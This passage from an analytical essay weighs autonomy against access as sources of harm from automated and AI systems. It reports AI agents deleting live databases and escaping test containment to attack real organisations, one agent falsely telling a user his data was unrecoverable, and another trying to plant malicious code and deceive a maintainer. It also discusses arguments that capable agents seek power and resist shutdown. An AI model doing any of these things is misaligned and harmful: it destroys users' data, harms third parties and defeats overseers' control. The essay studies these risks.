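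Lewontin's alternative is the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The table of losses above does the same for approval and access. The company can use it to see how much loss any particular change would prevent, but not to assign a percentage of the loss to autonomy. Starting from the riskiest set-up, restoring approval would prevent $800,000 a year (80% of the loss), and moving the agent to the test copy would prevent $990,000 (99%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because the two changes would prevent many of the same losses, so a company that has made one change gains less from the other.

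He allows one exception. If each factor makes the same difference whatever the value of the other, their effects add up, and we can say how much comes from each. The cost of approval is an example. An employee who spends a minute on each of 10,000 commands needs about 167 hours a year on either system. At $50 an hour, her time costs about $8,300, all of it due to approval. She prevents $8,000 of losses on the test copy, slightly less than her time costs, and $800,000 on the live system.

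Approval may therefore still matter a great deal, even though access accounts for 99% of the increase on one way of counting. Lewontin made the same point to geneticists. Even if all the variation in a trait were genetic, a simple change in the environment might still alter the trait completely. Otherwise nobody could treat inherited disorders of metabolism.

### When the factors don't simply multiply

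In the calculation, removing approval changes only q, the share of errors that someone catches, but in practice it may also change every other term in the formula.

An agent that no longer waits for an employee might take 50,000 actions a year instead of 10,000. On the live system, it would then make 50 uncaught errors, and the loss would rise from $200,000 to $5 million. That is a 25-fold increase, compared with a fivefold one if the number of actions stayed the same. The loss per job would be only five times as high if the agent also did five times as much useful work, but 25 times as high if it did the same work with more retries.

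Removing approval may also create new errors, because an unattended agent can build on a mistake that an employee would have stopped. If this doubles the error rate, removing approval raises the loss on the live system tenfold, to $2 million. But requiring approval can also do harm. An employee who approves half of a linked set of commands and rejects the rest may leave the database in a worse state than if she had approved them all. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly did some things that were wrong, although they had good reasons for them.

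Autonomy may also widen access. Suppose that without approval, there is a 1% chance each year that the agent gets from the test copy to the live system and works there all year. The expected loss for an unapproved agent on the test copy is then 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $19,900, almost twice the figure in the table. The company would have left the agent's access partly up to the agent without realizing it.

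The calculation treats every error on the live system as costing $100,000, but the total would also be $1 million if nine of the ten errors cost $10,000 each and one cost $910,000. An employee who caught eight of the small errors and missed the large one would catch 80% of the errors but prevent only 8% of the loss. If she caught the large one and seven small ones, she would still catch 80% of the errors but prevent 98% of the loss. A company that measures only how many errors its staff catch can't distinguish between these cases.

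We also can't assume that real factors multiply. *Causal models in epidemiology* says that the joint effect of two exposures, or of a gene and an exposure, on disease may be the sum of their separate effects, the product, or something else. Researchers have found it difficult to establish which, partly because they lack good data from large enough studies. Companies have used AI agents for only a few years, so the multiplication above can't predict a company's losses and is best treated as a way to check an argument.

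### Different routes to catastrophe

The problem is worse for catastrophes, where different kinds of event can lead to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers how AI might contribute to human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of human control. It rejects any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. In such a formula, a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero, so a chatbot with no autonomy would count as perfectly safe, even if its user wanted help with a biological weapon.

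They propose a separate function for each of four routes. Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four, so the middle column lists only the factors that differ. The right-hand column gives a small-scale equivalent for the database.

| Route | Additional factors | The database |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, and how far the system departs from its intended goals | The agent deletes the backups to save on storage. |
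| Misuse | How harmful the user's purpose is | An employee has the agent list customers in debt, approves every command and sells the list. |
| Organisational failure | How vulnerable the organisation is | Two departments each assume that the other keeps the backups. |
| Competitive deployment | Pressure to deploy | The company skips a month of testing because a rival has launched a similar service. |

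Persistence here means how long and how continuously the process runs, and strategic competence means the ability to anticipate opposition and adapt to it.

Autonomy appears in only one of the four functions, but Sienicki and Sienicki say that leaving a factor out of a simplified function doesn't show that it is irrelevant, and they mention that misuse may involve autonomous systems. One route can also contribute to another, for example when competition weakens safeguards or a badly run organisation gives a system more access than it needs. So we can't estimate the total risk by treating the routes as independent.

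Access appears in all four functions, but this may be only weak support for the view that access is the danger, because Sienicki and Sienicki define access broadly enough to include influence over readers. A system without access in this sense can't do harm, while an agent without autonomy still can if the person approving its steps is careless, deceived or malicious. This difference has limited practical use because a system that can't influence its readers is also useless to them.

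As Sienicki and Sienicki make clear, the framework has no measured scales or weights, so we can't use it to determine which route is most likely or how much any safeguard would help. It is useful because it shows what evidence an argument needs. For example, evidence that approval stops misaligned agents is of little use in assessing misuse.

They do use multiplication where it is justified. The probability of a permanent disaster is

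P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

The product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it doesn't require the factors to be independent. Requiring approval and limiting access might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and backups or spare infrastructure might make one easier to recover from. But the last term covers gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if the chance of a catastrophe fell to zero.

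## What accidents with automated systems show

The losses in the database example came from invented numbers, so they can't show which factor causes the harm in practice. Real accidents are better evidence, especially where investigators have published their findings. For each one, we can ask how independently the system acted, what it could affect, what fault set the accident off, and which single change would have prevented or limited the harm.

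The last question is counterfactual. It makes the same comparison as before, but for one event instead of an average.

Most of the systems below followed fixed rules and had no goals of their own, so a hidden goal cannot explain their accidents.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

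SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when the order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS and reused the switch that had formerly turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, orders that used the switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough.

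SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of $115 each. Knight could easily have absorbed any one of these losses. The SEC drew a similar lesson, that without proper controls the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

The orders went out too fast for anyone to approve them individually, but senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. While looking for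 the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If a program had enforced the limit and losses had stayed in proportion, Knight would have lost about $140,000, or somewhat more because some orders would already have been on their way to the market. Enforcing the limit would have worked even if nobody at Knight had known about Power Peg. A second technician checking the installation might have prevented the accident, but only by noticing the eighth server.

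### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The two cases differed in how much autonomy the system had. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

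In the first case, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado should have identified itself by answering an electronic signal, but its transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could also have queried the aircraft with a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

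A person approved the launch that downed the Tornado jet. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors and considered what would have happened without several of them. If the aircraft's transponder had replied, the battery would not have fired. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. The inquiry also named "autonomous" operation as a factor, using the word in yet another sense to mean that the crew was cut off from its headquarters. The machine was no more independent of its operators than usual, but the battery's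 communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The second case began when commanders tried to prevent a repeat of the first. They had crews keep the launchers on standby, with the computers in automatic mode, to allow a second look before any launch. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

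Nobody had decided to fire. In semi-automatic mode, someone would have had to, and the order to get ready would not have launched a missile. This is the best evidence in these cases for the view that autonomy itself is dangerous. It also shows the risk of adding a manual step to an automatic process, since the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

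The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance in the war and recommended more operator involvement and control. SpaceNews reported this as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy, which is a reasonable summary of one of the panel's three criticisms. The other two were that the identification system performed very poorly and that air-defence systems shared too little information. More operator control would probably have saved the F-18. Operators already controlled the launch against the Tornado, so more control would have helped there only if they had also had more time or better information.

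The panel's figures also show why a small error rate can be misleading. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. But it made only 11 engagements, the other nine against enemy missiles, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The designers had built an automatic process for heavy missile attacks, and the army used it among many friendly aircraft.

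Human control did limit the damage. Scharre points out that operators could halt the system after each mistake, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar put another friendly aircraft at risk by locking on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

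The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS. If a sensor showed the aircraft's nose pointing too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. False readings from one sensor on each aircraft set it off on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in total.

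MCAS followed a simple rule and performed a single function. It was dangerous because it could control so much of the aircraft and was so easily set off. Boeing had originally planned to let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised this to 2.5 degrees to cover low speeds. Boeing limited each movement but not the total, so MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots had countered it, for as long as the sensor showed the nose too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

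Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but never switched off the motor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so neither crew knew it existed.

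This is close to an experiment, because the software, its authority and the faulty sensor were the same on both days, and the outcome depended on whether the pilots found the right response in time. But an off-switch was not enough to make the system safe. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches and then couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand because their aircraft was flying too fast. After they restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

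Comparing the two sensors would have prevented both crashes. When American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, they required this comparison and also limited MCAS. It may now act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never too strongly for pilots to counter with the control column. These limits would protect passengers even if both sensors gave the same false reading.

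### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Ashmore's *When AI agents go rogue* says it is unclear whether the cause was a bug in the agent, a badly written prompt or a failure of the underlying model. No official body investigated, so the best-known account comes from the customer, Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with the agent. He said he had told it to make no changes, but this was only an instruction to the model, and the database carried out the deletion anyway. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

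Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. If they had already been separate, an agent working on the development copy could not have deleted the live records, whichever of Ashmore's three explanations is right. Requiring Lemkin's approval for the command would probably have saved the records too, since he had already said he wanted no changes.

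A better-documented accident, in February 2026, involved an agent that stayed within the access its owner had given it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-course platform DataTalks.Club, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform normally lists everything it will create, change or delete, then makes the changes after a second command.

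The agent ran a Terraform command that destroyed the course platform. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, the command removed the network, servers, database and automated backups, putting two and a half years of data at risk. AWS later restored a backup.

The reports disagree about whose fault this was. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Tom's Hardware blames poor supervision, and adds that Claude had advised Grigorev against running both websites on shared infrastructure but that he didn't want the trouble or cost of keeping them apart. A commenter on dsr12's forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) quotes Grigorev as saying that he let the agent run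 both Terraform steps instead of checking the list himself, and argues that checking is the whole point of having two steps.

These explanations are compatible. If the laptop had been set up correctly, the automation would have identified which system was live. If the websites had been kept separate, the command would probably have destroyed only the new one. If Grigorev had read the list, he would probably have seen his database on it. A backup that the agent couldn't delete would have kept the data safe, though it would not have prevented the outage. The agent had given good advice about separating the websites, but it was not careful later when it ran the command that destroyed the live system.

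Similar reports keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season.

### The accidents compared

The table gives one change for each accident, although most have several candidates.

| Accident | Independence | What it could affect | Fault | One change that would have helped |
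|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | It sent orders without approval while staff watched. | The firm's money and the stock market, with no enforced limit for the whole firm | Old code on one of eight servers | A program that enforced the $2 million limit |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The crew approved the launch. | Aircraft within range | A faulty transponder and broad criteria for identifying missiles | A working transponder |
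| Patriot and the F-18, 2003 | It fired as soon as the launchers were ready. | Aircraft within range | A false track caused by interference | Semi-automatic mode |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | It acted without asking, but pilots could switch it off. | The angle of the stabiliser, again and again | A false reading from one sensor | Comparing both sensors |
| Replit, 2025 | It ran the command without asking. | A live database | Unclear | Separate development and live databases |
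| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | It ran both steps without the owner checking the list. | The whole platform, including automated backups | A set-up mistake on a new laptop | Separate infrastructure for each website |

The least sophisticated systems did the most harm. Power Peg and MCAS could not plan, deceive or learn, but Power Peg lost $460 million and crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people. The two AI agents were far more capable in general, and both owners got their data back. A simple rule with wide authority can therefore do great harm without intelligence or aims of its own, if people can't correct a mistake before the damage becomes permanent. This doesn't show that intelligence is harmless, because neither AI agent controlled anything as dangerous as an aircraft's tail.

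How long people had to correct an error depended on the kind of harm as well as the machine's speed. A completed trade binds the firm at once, and the Patriot crew had about a minute, but a deleted database can be recovered if a copy survives. Grigorev's agent acted too fast for anyone to interrupt, but he still had time to ask AWS for help. A good backup can give data much of the protection that an attentive supervisor would.

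Requiring approval for each action would probably have saved the F-18 and the two databases. This safeguard was already in place for the Tornado, and it would have been useless for a router that makes 1,500 trades a second. It would also have made little sense for MCAS, whose purpose was to respond automatically.

Tighter limits on what the system could affect would have helped in the Knight, 737 MAX and two database cases, without stopping the system from doing its job. Knight's router didn't need to be able to build up billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and the coding agents didn't need to be able to delete everything. In the Patriot cases, such limits would have weakened the defence against real missiles. The army could have saved the Tornado by forbidding batteries to fire at anti-radiation missiles, but that would have left crews defenceless against a real one. Saving the F-18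 in the same way would have meant forbidding Patriot to fire at ballistic missiles, which was its main job.

Repairing the fault would have prevented five of the six accidents, all those whose fault we know. That is more than any other remedy, though partly because we are counting in hindsight. Knight would have had to find one piece of dead code among everything on its servers, without knowing that it mattered. An enforced limit would have protected against that fault and many others that Knight had never thought of. Other repairs were obvious in advance. The Defense Science Board said that many training exercises had already exposed the poor performance of Patriot's identification system, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

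### Choosing cases by their outcome

We can't estimate from these counts how well each safeguard works in general, because they include only cases where something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies require approval for their agents' actions and 1% of them have a serious accident, while 100 companies don't require approval and 10% of them do. Each group has ten accidents. Someone who studied only those 20 accidents would find approval in half of them and might conclude that it makes no difference, even though it cuts the risk by nine tenths. The same problem affects limits on access. When a limit works, there is no accident to investigate, so the cases we see are mostly ones where a company forgot to set a limit.

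To correct for this, we need to count the occasions on which nothing went wrong. For the 737 MAX, analysts could compare the two crashes with the number of flights. Patriot is harder to judge, because it looks much safer when its accidents are compared with the 41,000 sorties than with the 11 engagements. For coding agents, we would need to know how often people let them work on live databases without incident.

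We also can't use the last column of the table to divide up the blame, just as we couldn't divide up the database agent's losses. In the Tornado's case, a correct identification by the computer, a working electronic signal or a different judgement by the crew could each have saved the aircraft. Which change looks best also depends on its drawbacks, and accident reports describe the harm from a missing safeguard more fully than the drawbacks of having one. If Patriot crews had waited longer before firing, they would probably have spared the Tornado, but they might have been too late to stop a real missile.

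People set the reach of all these systems, and none of the systems looked for a way to extend it. Knight's router used the market connection that Knight had given it, MCAS moved the stabiliser it was built to move, and Grigorev's agent used his Terraform set-up. The evidence for limiting access therefore comes from systems that did not test the limits. In an accident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, however, the agent deleted the company's live data through a connection it had found for itself, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

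## Whether an autonomous system stays within the access it is given

The PocketOS accident is a problem for security engineers who think access is the danger, because they rely on people to set a system's access. W(x), the greatest harm a system could do with access x, is a useful limit only if the agent's access doesn't grow while it works. If an agent can widen its own access, x depends partly on how able the agent is, what it is trying to achieve and whether anyone is watching. Access is then partly a result of autonomy and capability, so the company can't treat it as a separate, fixed limit.

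Let e be the annual probability that the database agent, working without approval on the test copy, reaches the live system. In the earlier calculation, an e of only 1% almost doubled the expected loss. The engineers can accept this and still believe that properly configured limits keep e close to zero. Their opponents expect e to rise as agents become more capable and work unwatched for longer.

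### Why an agent might seek wider access

The best-known reason to expect a high e is the thesis of instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained the idea with a chess-playing robot, roughly as follows.

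1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Almost whatever the goal is, the system will achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, improves itself and gains resources.
3. So it has a reason to seek these things, although nobody asked it to.
4. A barrier that stops it from getting them is one more obstacle to its goal, so it will look for a way round.

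Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also try to steal resources and copy itself onto other machines. Most important for access, he thought it hopeless to use operating-system barriers to keep a truly intelligent system away from its own code.

Omohundro supported the first step with a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. He expected self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies from themselves.

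The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious on this point. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas most people have a good reason to file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If this is true, people can't count on a very intelligent system to share their values. But they may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because certain things would raise its chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping its final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.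 He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the reasons for doing so.

An agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources or access than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to count them again and again, as long as checking had no downside and there was nothing it preferred to do. Similarly, the database agent could finish removing duplicates and then seek access to the billing system in case there were more there.

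He adds qualifications that people often leave out. An agent may have no good reason to seek resources if they are hard to acquire or if its rivals have already secured them. His main example is a superintelligence with no rivals, which is very different from an agent that maintains a company's records.

None of these premises involves human approval. An agent that asks for approval before every step has the same reasons to obtain a password as one that never asks, although it has fewer chances to act on them. If the argument is sound, a capable system with goals is dangerous, and approval is one of several barriers it would have reason to bypass.

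### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; revised and published at a conference in 2021). They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time.

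"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the POWER of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward of each final outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two, it gets 2/3, and with three it gets 3/4. So states with more options tend to have more POWER.

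Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards for all four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those three with probability 3/4. So staying on is the best choice for three quarters of the agent's possible goals, even though none of those goals includes survival.

The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't uniformly random. Any reward function can be reshuffled by changing which states get which rewards. If the options open after one action include a copy of the options open after another, at least as many of all the possible reshuffled functions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. In the database example, the action with more options might be to get the administrator's password first, which leaves many ways to finish the job,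 and the other might be to finish it now.

This is a real result, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must follow an exactly optimal policy in a finite world whose current state it can always observe. The options must have the symmetry just described, and the results about avoiding shutdown apply to agents that give most weight to long-term reward. Most importantly, the theorem counts possible reward functions, but developers don't choose one at random, and a model trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue it or act optimally. So the theorem doesn't establish how likely a particular agent is to seek more access.

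Seeking POWER isn't always optimal either. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a small counterexample in which one step leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The step to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. Gaining power can delay a task. For example, an agent that only has to merge two records will finish sooner if it doesn't first try to get administrator access.

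### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the informal argument goes wrong at the third step. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, the administrator's password would help the database agent with almost any job, but the agent might spend hours looking for it, fail to find it, or get caught and switched off.

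He then investigates what a perfectly rational agent, Sia, would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He supposes that they are a random sample from all possible desires. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one act is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone.

Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. One is that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Another is that, in many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In his simplest example, she can keep her desires and pick either of two prizes, or change them and be certain to get one particular prize. If we know nothing about how much she wants each of these three results, there is a two-in-three chance that the one she wants most involves keeping her desires.

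The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten equally promising prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she will probably wait. This bias closely matches Turner and colleagues' result. It is the part of Gallow's analysis that supports the fear about access, since having a password usually gives a system more choices.

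But Gallow points out that having more choices is different from being safe or powerful. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans start with Russian roulette, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably play. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

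Defenders of instrumental convergence have told Gallow that a superintelligence could gain resources at very little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so their claim assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. His answer is only partly convincing, because the chance that an attempt fails depends on the agent's ability as well as its desires, and a plan that will probably fail is a poor way to achieve almost any goal. An agent that can easily find a password therefore has one less reason not to take it.

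Defenders can also object to the assumption that desires are random. Gallow makes this assumption for the sake of argument, and admits that training a system for a task may well make it want to do that task. Companies train agents for long jobs that need tools and permissions, so more access helps with these jobs far more often than with a random desire. But companies also train agents to follow rules and to stop when told, which random desires would seldom include. Training could therefore make an agent either more or less likely to seek access than Sia, and we can't work out which from mathematics about random goals. Gallow concludes that people need to study the desires future systems are likely to have.

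Sharadin attacks a different premise in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers two accounts, one based on raising the probability of the goal and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion. This is a problem for a thesis about all possible goals, but it matters less to the company, which can usually tell whether a password would help with the job it has assigned.

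Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow disagrees, and considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. The answer affects whether an agent would resist retraining, but it has little bearing on whether the agent would use a password it came across to finish today's job, because the agent's goal only has to last until the job is done.

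A more basic objection is that a program can't leave the space of options in which its goal is defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its designers let it search, so more computing power would never lead it to steal resources. This is a good reply to Omohundro if his robot can only search for chess moves. It doesn't rule out theft by an agent that can write and run code, because that agent's options already include most of what a person could do at the same computer.

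### Three sets of tests in 2026

In July and August 2026, people learned of several tests in which agents had affected real organisations. All were cybersecurity tests, so the agents were assigned to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

OpenAI meant its agents to work inside an isolated test, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules after the breach.

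Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It attributed them to a misconfiguration that gave internet access to models that had been told they had none.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a single test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

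| Tests | What people intended | What they set up | What the agents went after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work inside an isolated test | Containment with a gap in it | Hugging Face's live systems |
| Anthropic | A simulation without internet access | An internet connection, by mistake | Three organisations' real systems |
| AISI | A simulated network, with the internet for downloading tools | The same | Real people and organisations |

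In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the model took no such action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. That is weak evidence that those models are safe, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing nine independent runs without incident.

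The 21% figure isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5 either. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and that later agents found and used material an earlier one had left online. The runs therefore weren't independent. Some runs also had a faulty task description, which made the agent wrongly believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it.

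All these tests had weaker safeguards than ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid real people, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed this instruction. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

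### Faulty limits or capable agents

The limits in these incidents may have been faulty. Anthropic's partner had connected a simulation to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" for this reason. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together three different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic's and AISI's already had internet access. In all three cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests. AISI stresses that none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its own systems, and that it uses finer network controls in all its other tests.

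This reading is right that the easiest remedy is to restrict access. If Anthropic's tests had really been offline, its models would have attacked only the simulation, however capable they were.

But an internet connection doesn't by itself give access to other organisations' systems. Those organisations had their own limits, and Anthropic's models got past them. For an agent with an open connection, W(x) depends on what the agent could break into from there, and so on its capability. The bound still holds, but for a very capable agent it becomes too large to be useful. The company can calculate a useful bound only if it keeps the agent off the internet altogether, and OpenAI's test shows that containment can fail too.

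On the other reading, any fault in an agent's limits matters more when the agent is capable and works alone. Suppose someone has left an old password for the live system in a file on the test copy. A weaker model finds and uses it in one job in 100,000, and a stronger model in one job in 1,000. Over 10,000 jobs, the weaker model has about a 10% chance of reaching the live system, while the stronger model is almost certain to reach it. The company made the same mistake in both cases, but with the weaker model it could have gone unnoticed for years, as the dead code on Knight Capital's servers did.

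AISI's own account fits this. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models. The same access became more dangerous as models became more capable, and AISI says it didn't revisit its judgement quickly enough.

The best evidence that the model matters comes from further analyses that AISI and Anthropic published in October 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a particular point and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The 83% doesn't apply to tests in general, because the replays started from a situation that Mythos 5 had already created. But the models continued from the same point under similar conditions, so the wide gap in results points to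 a difference in their capability or propensity.

The agents worked without human approval in all of these tests, so we can't tell from the incidents how much of the problem came from autonomy in the narrow sense. Approval would have helped with the stray password only if the employee had noticed that the agent wasn't supposed to have it.

The incidents also support only part of the argument from instrumental convergence. AISI says the agent targeted other people's systems to complete its assigned task, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but nothing in AISI's report suggests that it was trying to preserve itself or gather resources for later. Attacking computers was also close to its assigned work, and an agent whose job is to archive orders has much less reason to do it. The PocketOS deletion adds to the evidence because it happened outside a cybersecurity test, although in that case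 someone had left the connection within the agent's reach.

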